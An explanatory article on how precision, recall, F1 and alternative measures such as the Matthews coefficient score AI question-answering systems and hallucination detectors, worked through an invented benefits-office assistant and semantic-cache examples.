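# Precision, recall and F1 for distinguishing grounded from hallucinated answers

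## Domain-restricted question answering and what precision, recall and F1 count

Precision is the share of a system's selections that are correct. Recall is the share of all the correct items that the system selects, and F1 combines the two into a single number. Librarians and engineers developed these measures between the 1950s and the 1970s to test document searches. Evaluators of question-answering systems now use them to report how often a system's answers are supported by its documents, how often the system makes something up, and how often it declines to answer a question it could have answered.

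This use is most natural for a domain-restricted system, which is allowed to answer questions only within a stated subject and from a given set of documents. For example, a bank's help assistant might be allowed to use only the bank's own terms and conditions. The operator first splits the documents into short passages and builds a searchable index of them. When a user asks a question, a search program compares it with the passages, by shared words or by numerical representations of their meaning, and returns the few that match best. A language model then receives the question, those passages and an instruction to answer from them alone. The user gets either an answer or a refusal.

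The system can refuse a question at several points along this path. The operator can add a filter at the front that rejects out-of-domain questions, those outside the subject the system is meant to serve, set a minimum match score for the search, or leave the decision to the language model. Errors can occur at the same points. If the search misses the one passage that matters, the model may refuse needlessly or fill the gap with something from its training data. Evaluators therefore count a question as answerable if the system's documents contain enough information to answer it, whether or not the search finds the passage.

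### Grounded and correct

An answer is grounded if the documents support every claim in it, and hallucinated if it makes at least one claim they do not support. An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, or with a reference answer that people have written or approved. An answer can be grounded but not correct, or the reverse.

In an invented example, a benefits office's assistant answers questions from the staff handbook. Under both the handbook and the law, claimants have 30 days to appeal a decision. The handbook still lists the savings limit as 6,000, although the legislature raised it to 8,000 last year.

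| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "You have 30 days to appeal." Handbook and law agree. | "The savings limit is 6,000." The handbook has this figure, and the figure is out of date. |
| Hallucinated | "The library next door helps people with the form for free." This is true, but it is in no document. | "You have 90 days to appeal." Neither the handbook nor the law supports it. |

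The savings answer could cost a claimant money, but the assistant did what its operator built it to do, and it is the handbook that needs correcting. The library answer is harmless but still counts as hallucinated, because the office has no approved text to check it against and the same process could as easily have produced the 90 days. A grader (the person or model that assigns the labels) who checks answers only against the documents will pass the savings answer and fail the library answer, while one who checks only against the facts will do the reverse. An assistant can therefore score high for grounded answers and still give a good deal of false advice if its documents contain enough errors.

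Information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in a collection, has an older idea similar to grounding. Van Rijsbergen's (1979) textbook chapter *Evaluation* describes "logical relevance", a notion he took from Cooper. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether hydrogen is a halogen, one writes both possible answers as statements. A stored sentence is logically relevant if it belongs to a smallest possible set of stored sentences from which one of those statements follows. The stored sentences need not be true, so a false sentence can be logically relevant, just as an outdated handbook can ground an answer. Van Rijsbergen thought the notion mattered for question answering but had little use in the retrieval systems of his day, since nobody had yet built one that could apply it. He returned to ordinary relevance, which the user decides, and the measures that follow were developed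 around it.

### From library searches to the F-measure

In 1955 Allen Kent and colleagues at the Battelle Memorial Institute in Ohio proposed "recall" and "pertinency" as measures of a search, according to the historical chapter *1949 – 1959 The dawn of computers*. In *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, Cleverdon (1991) described the large experiments he ran in England as librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, which were meant to settle a dispute among librarians over the best way to index technical reports. His team indexed 18,000 aeronautics papers under four rival systems and collected 1,200 test questions, each based on a single paper in the collection. A search succeeded if it found that paper, and the four systems had success rates of roughly 74 to 82%.

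That figure is a kind of recall, but a search that returned all 18,000 papers would have scored 100%. While planning a follow-up test on a metallurgical index, the Cranfield team realised that recall was of limited interest without precision, so they identified every relevant document for each of 104 questions. They then reduced the index from an average of twelve entries per paper to eight, five and three, and found that recall and precision moved in opposite directions.

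The second Cranfield experiment measured this properly. Cleverdon kept the collection to 1,400 documents because he wanted every document judged for relevance to every question. Six students spent three months screening the documents against 279 questions, and the researcher who had posed each question made the final judgement. In one run, a search that returned any document sharing at least one term with the question reached 95.0% recall at 0.9% precision. Summed over the questions, it returned 1,510 relevant documents and 159,122 irrelevant ones. When the search required four shared terms, the irrelevant documents dropped to 7,359 and precision rose to 7.6%, but recall fell below 40%. *Aslib Cranfield research project*, the project's results volume, reports the inverse relationship between recall and precision as conclusive whichever variable the experimenters changed, but limits all its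 results to the conditions of that one test.

Recall can't be computed without knowing everything that should have been found, and the students spent three months screening to establish that. Later competitions screened less exhaustively. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, recounts that in the early years of TREC, a series of retrieval competitions, the assessors judged only documents that at least one of the initial systems had returned. Better systems that came later lost precision when they found relevant documents that no earlier system had found.

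Any search sorts a collection into four groups. True positives (TP) are relevant documents that the search returned, and false positives (FP) are irrelevant documents that it returned. False negatives (FN) are relevant documents that it missed, and true negatives (TN) are irrelevant documents that it rightly left alone. "Positive" here means belonging to the positive class, the outcome whose detection the evaluator is scoring, which for a search is relevance. Then:

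precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The last formula descends from a measure that van Rijsbergen published in 1974 and repeated in his textbook. He called it E, for effectiveness, and it ran the other way, so that 0 was perfect. With P for precision, R for recall and a weight α between 0 and 1,

E = 1 − 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R).

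At α = 1/2, E is the number of documents that are relevant or returned but not both, divided by the number of relevant documents plus the number of returned documents. F1 is 1 − E, which equals the number of documents that are both relevant and returned, divided by the average size of the two sets.

The letter F is an accident. In 1992 Chinchor, in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, adopted the measure for the fourth Message Understanding Conference, a competition in which programs read messages about terrorist incidents and filled in forms with the details. She called it the F-measure and credited van Rijsbergen. But van Rijsbergen's F was a different function. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, pass on an account that goes back to the researcher David D. Lewis, by which the conference took the name from that other function by mistake. The weighted version that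 Chinchor printed is now standard:

Fβ = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Here β is the importance of recall relative to precision. A β of 2 makes recall twice as important as precision, a β of 0.5 makes it half as important, and a β of 1 gives F1. More exactly, in van Rijsbergen's derivation β is the ratio of precision to recall at which a user would just agree to swap a small amount of one for the same amount of the other.

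### Why a harmonic mean

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. It stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, which fixes the flaw in the first Cranfield score. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is relevant and the search returns the whole collection. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.0001. The ordinary average is 0.50, even though the search is useless, while the harmonic mean is 0.0002. Chinchor wanted F1 to penalize imbalance between precision and recall, though she had a milder case in mind. A program with 50% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.50, whereas one with 80% precision and 20% recall has the same ordinary average but an F1 of only 0.32.

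Van Rijsbergen argued from the preferences of users, who may give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall but refuse to make the same trade again. On a plot of precision against recall, the curves joining points that such a user finds equally good bend towards the origin. The harmonic mean produces curves of this shape, but so do other averages. He conceded that his theory did not single out one measure, and Christen and colleagues point out that the geometric mean (the square root of precision times recall) would serve as well, which makes the choice look arbitrary to them. Their deeper objection is that F1 does not estimate a probability, whereas precision estimates the probability that a given pick is right, and recall the probability that a given right item gets picked. There is a good case for using some mean that penalizes a large gap between precision and recall, but only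 a weak one for choosing the harmonic mean in particular.

### Three assistants at a benefits office

Suppose now that the benefits office tests its assistant on 1,000 questions. The handbook contains the answer to 800 of them. The other 200 are unanswerable, some because the handbook has a gap and some because they have nothing to do with benefits. To keep the arithmetic clean, assume that every grounded answer is also responsive, meaning that it addresses the question the claimant asked. (A real assistant can quote the handbook faithfully and miss the point.)

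The office compares three systems. System A answers most questions and refuses when the match looks poor. System B always answers. System C refuses every question, which makes it impractical but useful for checking a score.

The positive class here is "grounded answer", and choosing a different one would change the numbers. A search either returns a document or leaves it, but an assistant can also give a wrong answer in place of a right one, and no single cell of the four covers that. Chinchor's form-filling competition had the same difficulty, and her categories fit the assistant exactly. She separated correct entries, incorrect entries where a correct one existed, missing entries, spurious entries where the form should have stayed blank, and blanks that were rightly blank. She also gave half credit for partly correct entries, which the office can do without. Precision divided the correct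 entries by all entries the program made, and recall divided them by all entries it should have made, so an incorrect entry counted in both denominators.

| Question and response | Counts as | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, grounded answer | TP | 600 | 720 | 0 |
| Answerable, hallucinated answer | FP and FN | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Answerable, refusal | FN | 160 | 0 | 800 |
| Unanswerable, hallucinated answer | FP | 20 | 200 | 0 |
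| Unanswerable, refusal | TN | 180 | 0 | 200 |

System A's 40 hallucinated answers to answerable questions count twice, once because the assistant gave an unsupported answer and once because the claimant missed out on a grounded one. A's four totals therefore add up to 1,040 on a test of 1,000 questions. For the same reason, a hallucinated answer to an answerable question adds 2 to the denominator of F1, while a refusal adds 1.

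System A gave 660 answers, of which 600 were grounded, so its precision is 600/660, or 0.91. It should have given 800 grounded answers and gave 600, so its recall is 0.75. Its F1 is 1,200 / (1,200 + 60 + 200), which is 0.82. The same steps for the other two systems give:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.72 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0 |
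| Hallucinated answers | 60 | 280 | 0 |

System C gave no answers, so its precision is 0/0. Christen and colleagues set precision to 0 by convention in such cases. F1 calculated directly from counts needs no convention because it is 0/800, which equals 0.

Systems A and B differ by only two hundredths in F1, although B gave 280 hallucinated answers and A gave 60. B also gave 120 more grounded answers, which almost offset the 220 extra hallucinated ones in the F1 formula. They may not offset the harm in practice, because a claimant whom A refuses to answer can ask a member of staff, while one whom B misinforms may not find out until the payment fails to arrive.

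Replacing the harmonic mean with another average would change little. The ordinary averages of precision and recall are 0.83 for A and 0.81 for B, and the geometric means are 0.83 and 0.80. The weighting has far more effect. At β = 0.5, which favours precision, A scores 0.87 and B scores 0.75. At β = 2, which favours recall, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.86. The two systems tie at a β of about 1.14, and very few offices could say whether their own β is above or below that. An office that cared only slightly more about recall than about precision would end up buying System B.

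Even when β is fixed, the relative weight on precision and recall varies somewhat with their values. Christen and colleagues show that F1 equals an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall in which the weight on recall is P / (P + R). That weight is 0.55 for A and 0.44 for B, so recall counts more in A's score than in B's, although the office did not choose this difference.

Classifiers with exactly the same F1 can differ even more. In an example from the same review, two classifiers each sort 1,000 items, of which 300 are positive. One has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, the other 0.654 and 0.933, and both have an F1 of 0.769. The first wrongly labels 12 items positive and the second 148. Christen and colleagues conclude that nobody should report an F-measure without the precision and recall behind it. Following that advice would help the benefits office considerably,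 since the buyer could see from precisions of 0.91 and 0.72 that 9% of A's answers and 28% of B's are hallucinated.

Precision, recall and F1 all leave out correct refusals of unanswerable questions. System A made 180 of them, and if it correctly refused another ten thousand requests for recipes, its F1 would stay at 0.82. This is useful in document search because, as *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) explains, correctly excluding an arbitrarily large number of irrelevant documents should not inflate the score. Powers accepts this argument for retrieval but rejects it for most other systems, where the negative cases also matter. They matter for an assistant restricted to a handbook, since part of its job is to refuse questions outside the handbook.

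System C misled nobody and handled all 200 unanswerable questions correctly, but its F1 is 0. A fourth system that invented an answer to every one of the 1,000 questions would also have an F1 of 0. F1 therefore misses a difference between the two systems that a claimant would easily notice.

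## Which outcome is counted as the positive, and how common it is

System C, which refused every question, has an F1 of 0 because the office chose "grounded answer" as the positive class. If the office had chosen "should be refused", 200 of System C's 1,000 refusals would count as correct, giving it a precision of 0.20, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. The system that invented an answer to every question would have an F1 of 0 under either choice, so F1 distinguishes it from System C only when "should be refused" is the positive class.

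Evaluators face the same choice with a detector, a program or model that labels an answer as grounded or hallucinated. An operator can place one between the assistant and the user and hold back every answer it flags as hallucinated. Suppose the benefits office does this with System A, which gave 660 answers, 60 of them hallucinated. Suppose also that the detector flags 80% of the hallucinated answers and passes 95% of the grounded ones.

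| | Flagged as hallucinated | Passed as grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers (60) | 48 | 12 |
| Grounded answers (600) | 30 | 570 |

With "hallucinated" as the positive class, precision is 48/78, or 0.62, recall is 0.80, and F1 is 96 / (96 + 30 + 12), or 0.70. With "grounded" as the positive class, precision is 570/582, or 0.98, recall is 0.95, and F1 is 1,140 / (1,140 + 12 + 30), or 0.96.

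The detector makes the same 42 errors whichever class is counted as positive. F1 weighs those errors against the true positives only, which number 48 when "hallucinated" is the positive class and 570 when "grounded" is. F1 ignores true negatives, and when "grounded" is the positive class, these are the 48 hallucinated answers the detector caught, even though the office bought it to catch them. With the same positive class, a detector that approved all 660 answers would have an F1 of 0.95, so 0.96 is barely an improvement.

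Medical researchers conventionally treat the abnormal condition, usually the disease, as the positive class (Chicco and Jurman, 2020, *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*). By analogy, "hallucinated" should be the positive class for a hallucination detector. Readers can't tell whether an F1 of 0.96 is good without knowing which class is positive.

### Precision depends on prevalence

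Prevalence is the share of all items that belong to the positive class. Write it as π, and write s for sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and c for specificity, the share of negative items that the detector correctly leaves alone. Here s is 0.80 and c is 0.95. Among N answers there are πN hallucinated ones, of which the detector catches sπN. There are (1 − π)N grounded ones, of which it wrongly flags (1 − c)(1 − π)N. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

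precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

and putting the same counts into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2sπ / (π + sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

A detector's precision and F1 therefore depend on how many of the answers it is given are hallucinated, even if s and c stay the same. In a test set of 1,000 answers, half of them hallucinated, this detector correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 25, which gives a precision of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.86. At System A's prevalence of 9%, F1 is 0.70. If the office improves the assistant until only 2% of its answers are hallucinated, the same detector correctly flags 16 answers in 1,000 and wrongly flags 49, so its precision falls to 0.25 and its F1 to 0.38. Recall is 0.80 in all three cases.

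Building a test set half and half makes sensitivity easier to measure. A natural sample of 1,000 answers at 2% prevalence has only 20 hallucinated answers, too few to measure sensitivity well, whereas a balanced set of the same size has 500. But an evaluator should not assume that precision or F1 measured on the balanced set will hold for the assistant. The evaluator should instead take sensitivity and specificity from the balanced set and put them into the formula with the prevalence expected in use.

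That correction assumes that the hallucinated answers in the test are about as hard to spot as those the assistant produces in use. It also magnifies small errors. A test with 500 grounded answers estimates a specificity of 0.95 only to within about two percentage points. That uncertainty puts precision between 0.92 and 0.96 on the balanced set, but between 0.19 and 0.35 at 2% prevalence.

The detector setting with the higher F1 on a balanced test set can also have the lower F1 on an office's own answers. Most detectors give each answer a score and flag the answer when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the office could also run this detector at a stricter setting, which catches 95% of hallucinated answers but wrongly flags 15% of grounded ones. On the balanced set, the stricter setting has the higher F1, at 0.90 against 0.86. On System A's 660 answers, it catches 57 hallucinated answers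 and wrongly flags 90 grounded ones, and its F1 is lower, at 0.55 against 0.70.

### The published case against F1

Powers assumes that a program should get no credit for guessing. His example is software that labels parts of speech. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb about 10%, and some programs called it a noun every time. With "noun" as the positive class, such a program has 100% recall and 90% precision, so its F1 is 0.95. Any average of precision and recall would fall between 90% and 100%, so using a different mean or changing β would not remove the credit for guessing. He concludes that F1 is biased towards whatever is common and that a better program can get a worse score.

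Powers is right that F1 gives credit for guessing, but most of that credit disappears when the positive class is rare. If the benefits office's detector catches 48 of the 60 hallucinated answers but wrongly flags 60 grounded ones, its F1 with "grounded" as the positive class is 0.94. A detector that labels every answer grounded catches no hallucinations, yet scores 0.95. With "hallucinated" as the positive class, that second detector's F1 falls to 0, and a detector that flags every answer gets the credit for guessing instead. A detector that labels every item positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of items that are positive, π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). That is 0.95 when 91% of the items are positive and 0.17 when 9% are.

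Some of Powers's other objections matter less here. F1 is identical to positive specific agreement, a statistic for comparing two raters of equal standing, and Powers thinks it odd to use it when one of the two is the truth and the other is the program being tested. He also points out that 1 − F1 is not a proper distance. The sets {R} and {P} are each 1/3 from {R, P} but 1 from each other, so the path through {R, P} is shorter than the direct one. That would be a problem for clustering documents, but it matters little for comparing two detectors.

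His objection to averaging F1 scores is more practical. F1 divides by the average size of two groups, the real positives and the flagged items, so it is not a share of any actual group of answers. Suppose an evaluator runs the original detector on 1,000 answers at 50% prevalence and another 1,000 at 2%. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.62, but pooling the counts and computing F1 once gives 0.82. Anyone who reports "average F1 across datasets" has to say which method they used, and the average of separate scores depends heavily on how the datasets were built.

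In *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, Hand and Christen start from a different premise, that the problem and the user should determine the relative importance of precision and recall. F1 can be written as a weighted arithmetic average of the two. The weight on recall differed between Systems A and B, and it falls as a program labels more items positive. On System A's answers, recall's weight is 0.43 at the original setting, which flags 78 answers, and 0.29 at the strict setting, which flags 147. Hand and Christen conclude that using F1 means judging different programs by different criteria, and that a comparison is fair only if the programs' thresholds are set so that they all label the same number of items positive.

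Hand and Christen make clear that their argument depends on reading F1 as an ordinary average. F1 read as a harmonic mean gives the reciprocals of precision and recall equal weight for every detector. I would not call F1 incoherent because of their argument, but a buyer who sees "equal weight" will probably think in percentage points, and on that scale the weights do change from one detector to another. Comparing detectors when each flags the same number of answers is a sensible extra check if their thresholds can be adjusted. It is less useful for choosing a threshold, since two settings of one detector nearly always flag different numbers of answers.

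Chicco and Jurman hold that a good score should require good results on both classes. In their first example, 91 patients are sick and 9 are healthy, and a classifier correctly labels 90 of the sick but none of the healthy. Its F1 is 0.947. In their second, 50 are sick and 50 are healthy, and the classifier correctly labels 47 of the sick but only 5 of the healthy. Its F1 is 0.662. They consider both scores misleading, which is true if the scores are read as marks out of one. Calling every patient sick would score slightly higher in both cases, at 0.953 and 0.667. Reporting that baseline beside F1 would show that neither classifier does better than calling everyone sick.

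Chicco and Jurman also tested five methods on gene readings from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. K-nearest neighbours had the highest F1, 0.87, but correctly identified only 52% of the healthy people. Gradient boosting had an F1 of 0.81 and correctly identified 69% of the healthy people and 85% of the patients. It came first on the Matthews correlation coefficient, the measure Chicco and Jurman recommend. The two measures put different methods first, but it would be rash to conclude which method is better. Each test used only about a dozen people, and the table omits the spread of results across the ten repetitions.

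### When true negatives can be left out

The defence of F1 comes from tasks where true negatives can't be counted. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, point to studies in which people search the internet or mark phrases in a text. The number of unmarked phrases is indefinite because readers would divide the text differently. Without that number, one can't compute Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

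Kappa approaches F1 as the number of true negatives grows, which the blog post *F-measure* (2025) sets out to demonstrate with a few lines of code. For the detector with 48 true positives, 30 false positives and 12 false negatives, kappa is 0.66 with 570 true negatives and 0.69 with 5,700, close to the F1 of 0.70. When there are very many true negatives, leaving them out therefore makes almost no difference, even for someone who wants a correction for chance.

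The defence still works in record linkage, the task of deciding which records in two databases refer to the same person, where the number of cases is finite. Hand and Christen give an example with two lists of about 224,000 North Carolina voters each, which make some 50 billion possible pairs. A program that declared none of them a match would be more than 99.999% accurate. In practice, the software first discards pairs that look nothing alike. In this example, that left about 3.5 million pairs, including 124,597 true matches, so declaring no matches would be 96.4% accurate. The number of true negatives depends on how coarse the first filter is, so it is a poor measure of how well the program decides the hard cases.

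Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020, *F∗*) accept leaving out the true negatives for search, fraud detection and record linkage, but not for medical diagnosis, where healthy people have an obvious interest in being cleared. They propose F∗, which is TP / (TP + FP + FN), as a more readable substitute for F1. The detector's F∗ is 48/90, or 0.53, so 53% of the answers that were hallucinated or flagged were both. F∗ is easier to explain than F1, but it always ranks systems in the same order, so it does not solve the problem of the positive class.

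A grader can label all 660 of the assistant's answers, so the true negatives can be counted, as they can be for patients but not for web pages. The original reason for leaving true negatives out of precision, recall and F1, that nobody could count them, therefore doesn't apply here. Each of the 570 true negatives is a grounded answer that a claimant received without interference.

Leaving out the true negatives does little harm if "hallucinated" is the positive class and every detector is tested on the same answers. The number of grounded answers is then fixed, so each extra false alarm turns a true negative into a false positive, which F1 does count. Powers mentions this argument and objects that it fails when a system has no true positives, because F1 is then 0 whatever else the system did. That is correct, but an office is unlikely to buy a detector that caught no hallucinations in testing.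 The omission is more serious when the test sets differ, or when "grounded" is the positive class, because the true negatives are then the caught hallucinations. Christen and colleagues would allow F1 only with clear evidence that errors on one of the two classes do not matter. *Selecting a classification performance measure* replies to Powers that whether to ignore the negatives depends on one's aims. I think Christen and colleagues' rule is too strict for a detector, provided that the evaluator reports the number of false alarms next to the score.

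### The proposed replacements

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the true labels and the assigned ones, coded as 0 and 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC ranges from −1, when every label is wrong, to 1, when every label is right, and its expected value for labels chosen by coin toss is 0. Swapping the classes exchanges TP with TN and FP with FN, which doesn't change the formula, so the detector has an MCC of 0.67 on System A's answers whichever class is positive. Chicco and Jurman's classifier that labeled nearly everyone sick has an MCC of −0.03.

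Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.875 for the detector. Powers prefers to rescale it as informedness, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The detector's informedness is 0.75 and the rubber stamp's is 0, which meets his objection to giving credit for guessing.

The P4 metric is the harmonic mean of four proportions: precision and recall for the positive class, and precision and recall for the negative class. It equals 4 × TP × TN / (4 × TP × TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN)), and it is close to 0 if any of the four proportions is close to 0.

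Macro-averaged F1, or macro F1, treats each class in turn as the positive one and averages the results. Researchers use the name for two different calculations. Some average the F1 scores of the two classes, while others average the two precisions and the two recalls first, then take the harmonic mean of those averages. Chicco and Jurman call the second version "micro", a term other researchers use for pooled counts. The table gives every measure for the original detector at the three prevalences.

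| | 50% hallucinated | 9% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, "hallucinated" positive | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| F1, "grounded" positive | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| P4 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Macro F1, average of the two F1 scores | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1, from averaged precision and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

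All the replacements pass the swap test, but only balanced accuracy keeps the same value when prevalence changes. Chicco and Jurman describe the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as unaffected by the problem of unbalanced datasets, and *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, also recommends it for such data. This is true in that a classifier can't get a high MCC by always guessing the common class, but an MCC from a balanced test still can't be compared with one from real use. MCC is the geometric mean of informedness and markedness when both are positive. Informedness does not depend on prevalence, but markedness, Powers's term for the sum of the two classes' precisions minus 1, does. For this detector, markedness drops from 0.77 at 50% prevalence to 0.24 at 2%.

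MCC is also undefined in some cases. The rubber stamp never flags anything, so its MCC is 0/0, which Chicco and Jurman set to 0 by a limiting argument. If the test set has only one class and the detector classifies every answer correctly, they set MCC to 1. So if an assistant produced 660 answers, all grounded, a detector that passed all of them would have an MCC of 1, and one that wrongly flagged a single answer would have an MCC of 0. F1 with "hallucinated" as the positive class has the same jump, under their convention for that case. On a set with no hallucinated answers, the evaluator should report the number of false alarms instead.

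Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness. It is as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%, even though at 2% three out of four flags are false alarms and reviewers may soon stop checking them. P4 does reflect the false alarms, because precision is one of its four components, but readers can't tell from a P4 of 0.54 which component is low.

The two kinds of macro F1 are close for this detector but can differ widely for others. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and a detector flags every answer except 10 grounded ones. In each class, either precision or recall is 1 and the other is near 0, so both F1 scores are tiny and their average is 0.03. But the averaged precision and averaged recall are both about 0.51, and so is the macro F1 computed from them. A detector that labels every answer grounded scores 0.49 on either definition, if its undefined precision is counted as 0. It ranks far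 ahead of the first detector when the F1 scores are averaged, but slightly behind when F1 is computed from the averaged precision and recall. Averaging the F1 scores is safer because a very low precision or recall in either class is enough to lower the result, but any published macro F1 needs its formula beside it.

These metrics don't settle which setting the benefits office should use. On System A's answers, the original setting scores higher than the strict one on F1 with "hallucinated" as the positive class, on MCC (0.67 to 0.55), on P4 and on macro F1, while the strict setting scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.90 to 0.875). The strict setting catches 9 more hallucinated answers but holds back 60 more grounded ones, so it is better if letting one hallucinated answer through does more harm than holding back about seven grounded ones. At 2% prevalence that number would be about 33,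 and on the balanced test set it would be less than one. Hand and Christen report that doctors find it very hard to quantify this kind of trade-off. Benefits office staff may too, but they can at least discuss whether a wrong appeal deadline is worse than seven unnecessary phone calls, which is easier than discussing β.

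## Systems that answer from a fixed set of stored answers

A detector checks text that a language model has already written. An operator can instead have the system write nothing and only choose from a fixed set of approved answers. Chatbots typically worked this way before language models. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report for the American research organisation MITRE, suggest keeping approved answers for high-stakes questions even when a language model handles the rest. They cite cases in which generated answers went wrong. Air Canada had to refund a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and New York City's chatbot gave answers that conflicted with the city's policies.

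To build such a system, the benefits office would first write a set of entries, each pairing a question with an approved answer. A program called an encoder turns each stored question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. When a claimant asks a question, the encoder turns that into an embedding too. The system then compares the new embedding with each stored one, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the similarity of the closest entry passes a threshold, the system returns that entry's answer word for word. Otherwise it declines to answer or passes the claimant to staff.

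*A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same rule for a semantic cache, which stores a language model's answers and reuses them when a new question means nearly the same as an old one. Most of the measurements below come from such caches. People usually haven't approved the cached answers, but the matching works and fails in the same way.

Some systems combine stored and generated answers. *KumbhDoot* (Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar, 2026) describes an assistant for pilgrims at the Kumbh Mela, a mass religious gathering in India. The assistant returns approved records when the match is strong, and calls a language model only when the match is weak, the request has several parts or the answer depends on live data. The researchers have not yet run a controlled evaluation, so nobody knows how often it returns the right record.

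### Precision and recall on a ranked list

A generated answer is new text each time, so a grader has to read it before scoring it. A stored-answer system can only return one of its entries or decline. Suppose the benefits office writes 300 entries and tests them on its 1,000 questions. That makes 300,000 question-entry pairs, fewer than the 390,600 question-document pairs in the second Cranfield experiment. Graders can label every pair as relevant or irrelevant before the system runs, and the office can still use the labels if it changes the threshold or buys a different search program. The labels also give the total number of relevant entries, which is needed to calculate recall.

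Precision and recall therefore measure retrieval here, as they did for Cleverdon. Grounding does not need to be measured, because the approved text supports every answer copied from it. The comparison of Systems A, B and C assumed that every grounded answer also addressed the claimant's question. For a stored-answer system, that assumption would hide the main error, returning an approved answer to a different question.

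Evaluators usually score the top of the ranking, down to some position k:

precision at k = relevant entries among the first k / k

recall at k = relevant entries among the first k / all relevant entries in the collection

The reciprocal rank of a question is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant entry, or 0 if the search finds none. Mean reciprocal rank is the average over all questions.

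Suppose a claimant asks how to appeal, and the collection contains three relevant passages. The search returns five passages, and the first and fourth are relevant. Precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.40. Recall at 5 is 2/3, or 0.67. There are two true positives, three false positives and one false negative, so F1 is 4 / (4 + 3 + 1), or 0.50. The reciprocal rank is 1 because the first passage returned is relevant.

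If the same two passages had ranked second and fourth, precision, recall and F1 would be unchanged, but the reciprocal rank would be 0.5. A system that returns only its top match would then give the claimant an irrelevant answer.

The choice of k also limits the scores. With three relevant passages, precision at 5 can't exceed 0.60 and recall at 1 can't exceed 0.33. For a system that returns a single answer, counting questions is more useful than counting passages. Recall is then the number of questions for which the system returned a valid entry, divided by the number that have a valid entry in the collection.

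Reciprocal rank and recall can favour different search methods. *Local Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Document QA* (Astrino, 2025) tested search methods on 9,706 queries from MS MARCO, a set of real questions to the Bing search engine. Matching by embeddings alone had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.315 and a recall at 10 of 0.605. Adding keyword matching raised recall to 0.620 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank to 0.250. The combined search may suit a language model that reads all ten passages, but it would be a poor choice for a system that returns only the first.

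Astrino also defines recall at k differently, as the share of queries with at least one relevant passage among the first k. The appeal question would score 1 on that definition and 0.67 on the usual one, so recall figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

### Raising the threshold

Suppose the office's 300 entries cover 600 of the 1,000 test questions. Of the other 400, 200 have answers in the handbook but no entry, and 200 are unanswerable. The invented results below show the effect of raising the threshold.

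| Threshold | Valid answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 540 | 260 | 200 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 450 | 70 | 480 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 240 | 10 | 750 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Raising the threshold never increases recall, because the system would also return every remaining answer at the lower threshold. Precision usually rises, but not always. Moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers F1 and removes 210 valid answers along with 60 wrong ones. The change is still worthwhile if one wrong answer does more harm than losing 3.5 valid ones.

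*TweakLLM* (2025) measured this trade-off on pairs of similar questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, precision was about 0.9, so roughly one reused answer in ten did not properly address the question. At a threshold of 0.97, one of the matching models reached a precision of 0.97, but its recall dropped to about 0.2. According to *TweakLLM*, even that precision is too low for real services, which typically need 99% or more.

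Choosing a better threshold would not solve this. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), drawing on an earlier cache called vCache, reports that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why no single threshold can separate them when they overlap. If one question has a similarity of 0.84 to an entry that answers it, and another has a similarity of 0.88 to the same entry, which does not answer it, any threshold low enough to accept the first question also accepts the second.

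Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, replace the fixed threshold with a limit on errors. The operator sets the largest acceptable share of wrong answers, and the cache accepts as many matches as it can within that limit. They found that vCache, which learns a separate rule for each entry, made only 12 to 55% of the errors it was allowed on three public streams of questions, so it passed up answers it could have reused. Their own cache pools risk estimates across groups of paraphrases and reused 40% more answers than vCache on shuffled versions of the streams.

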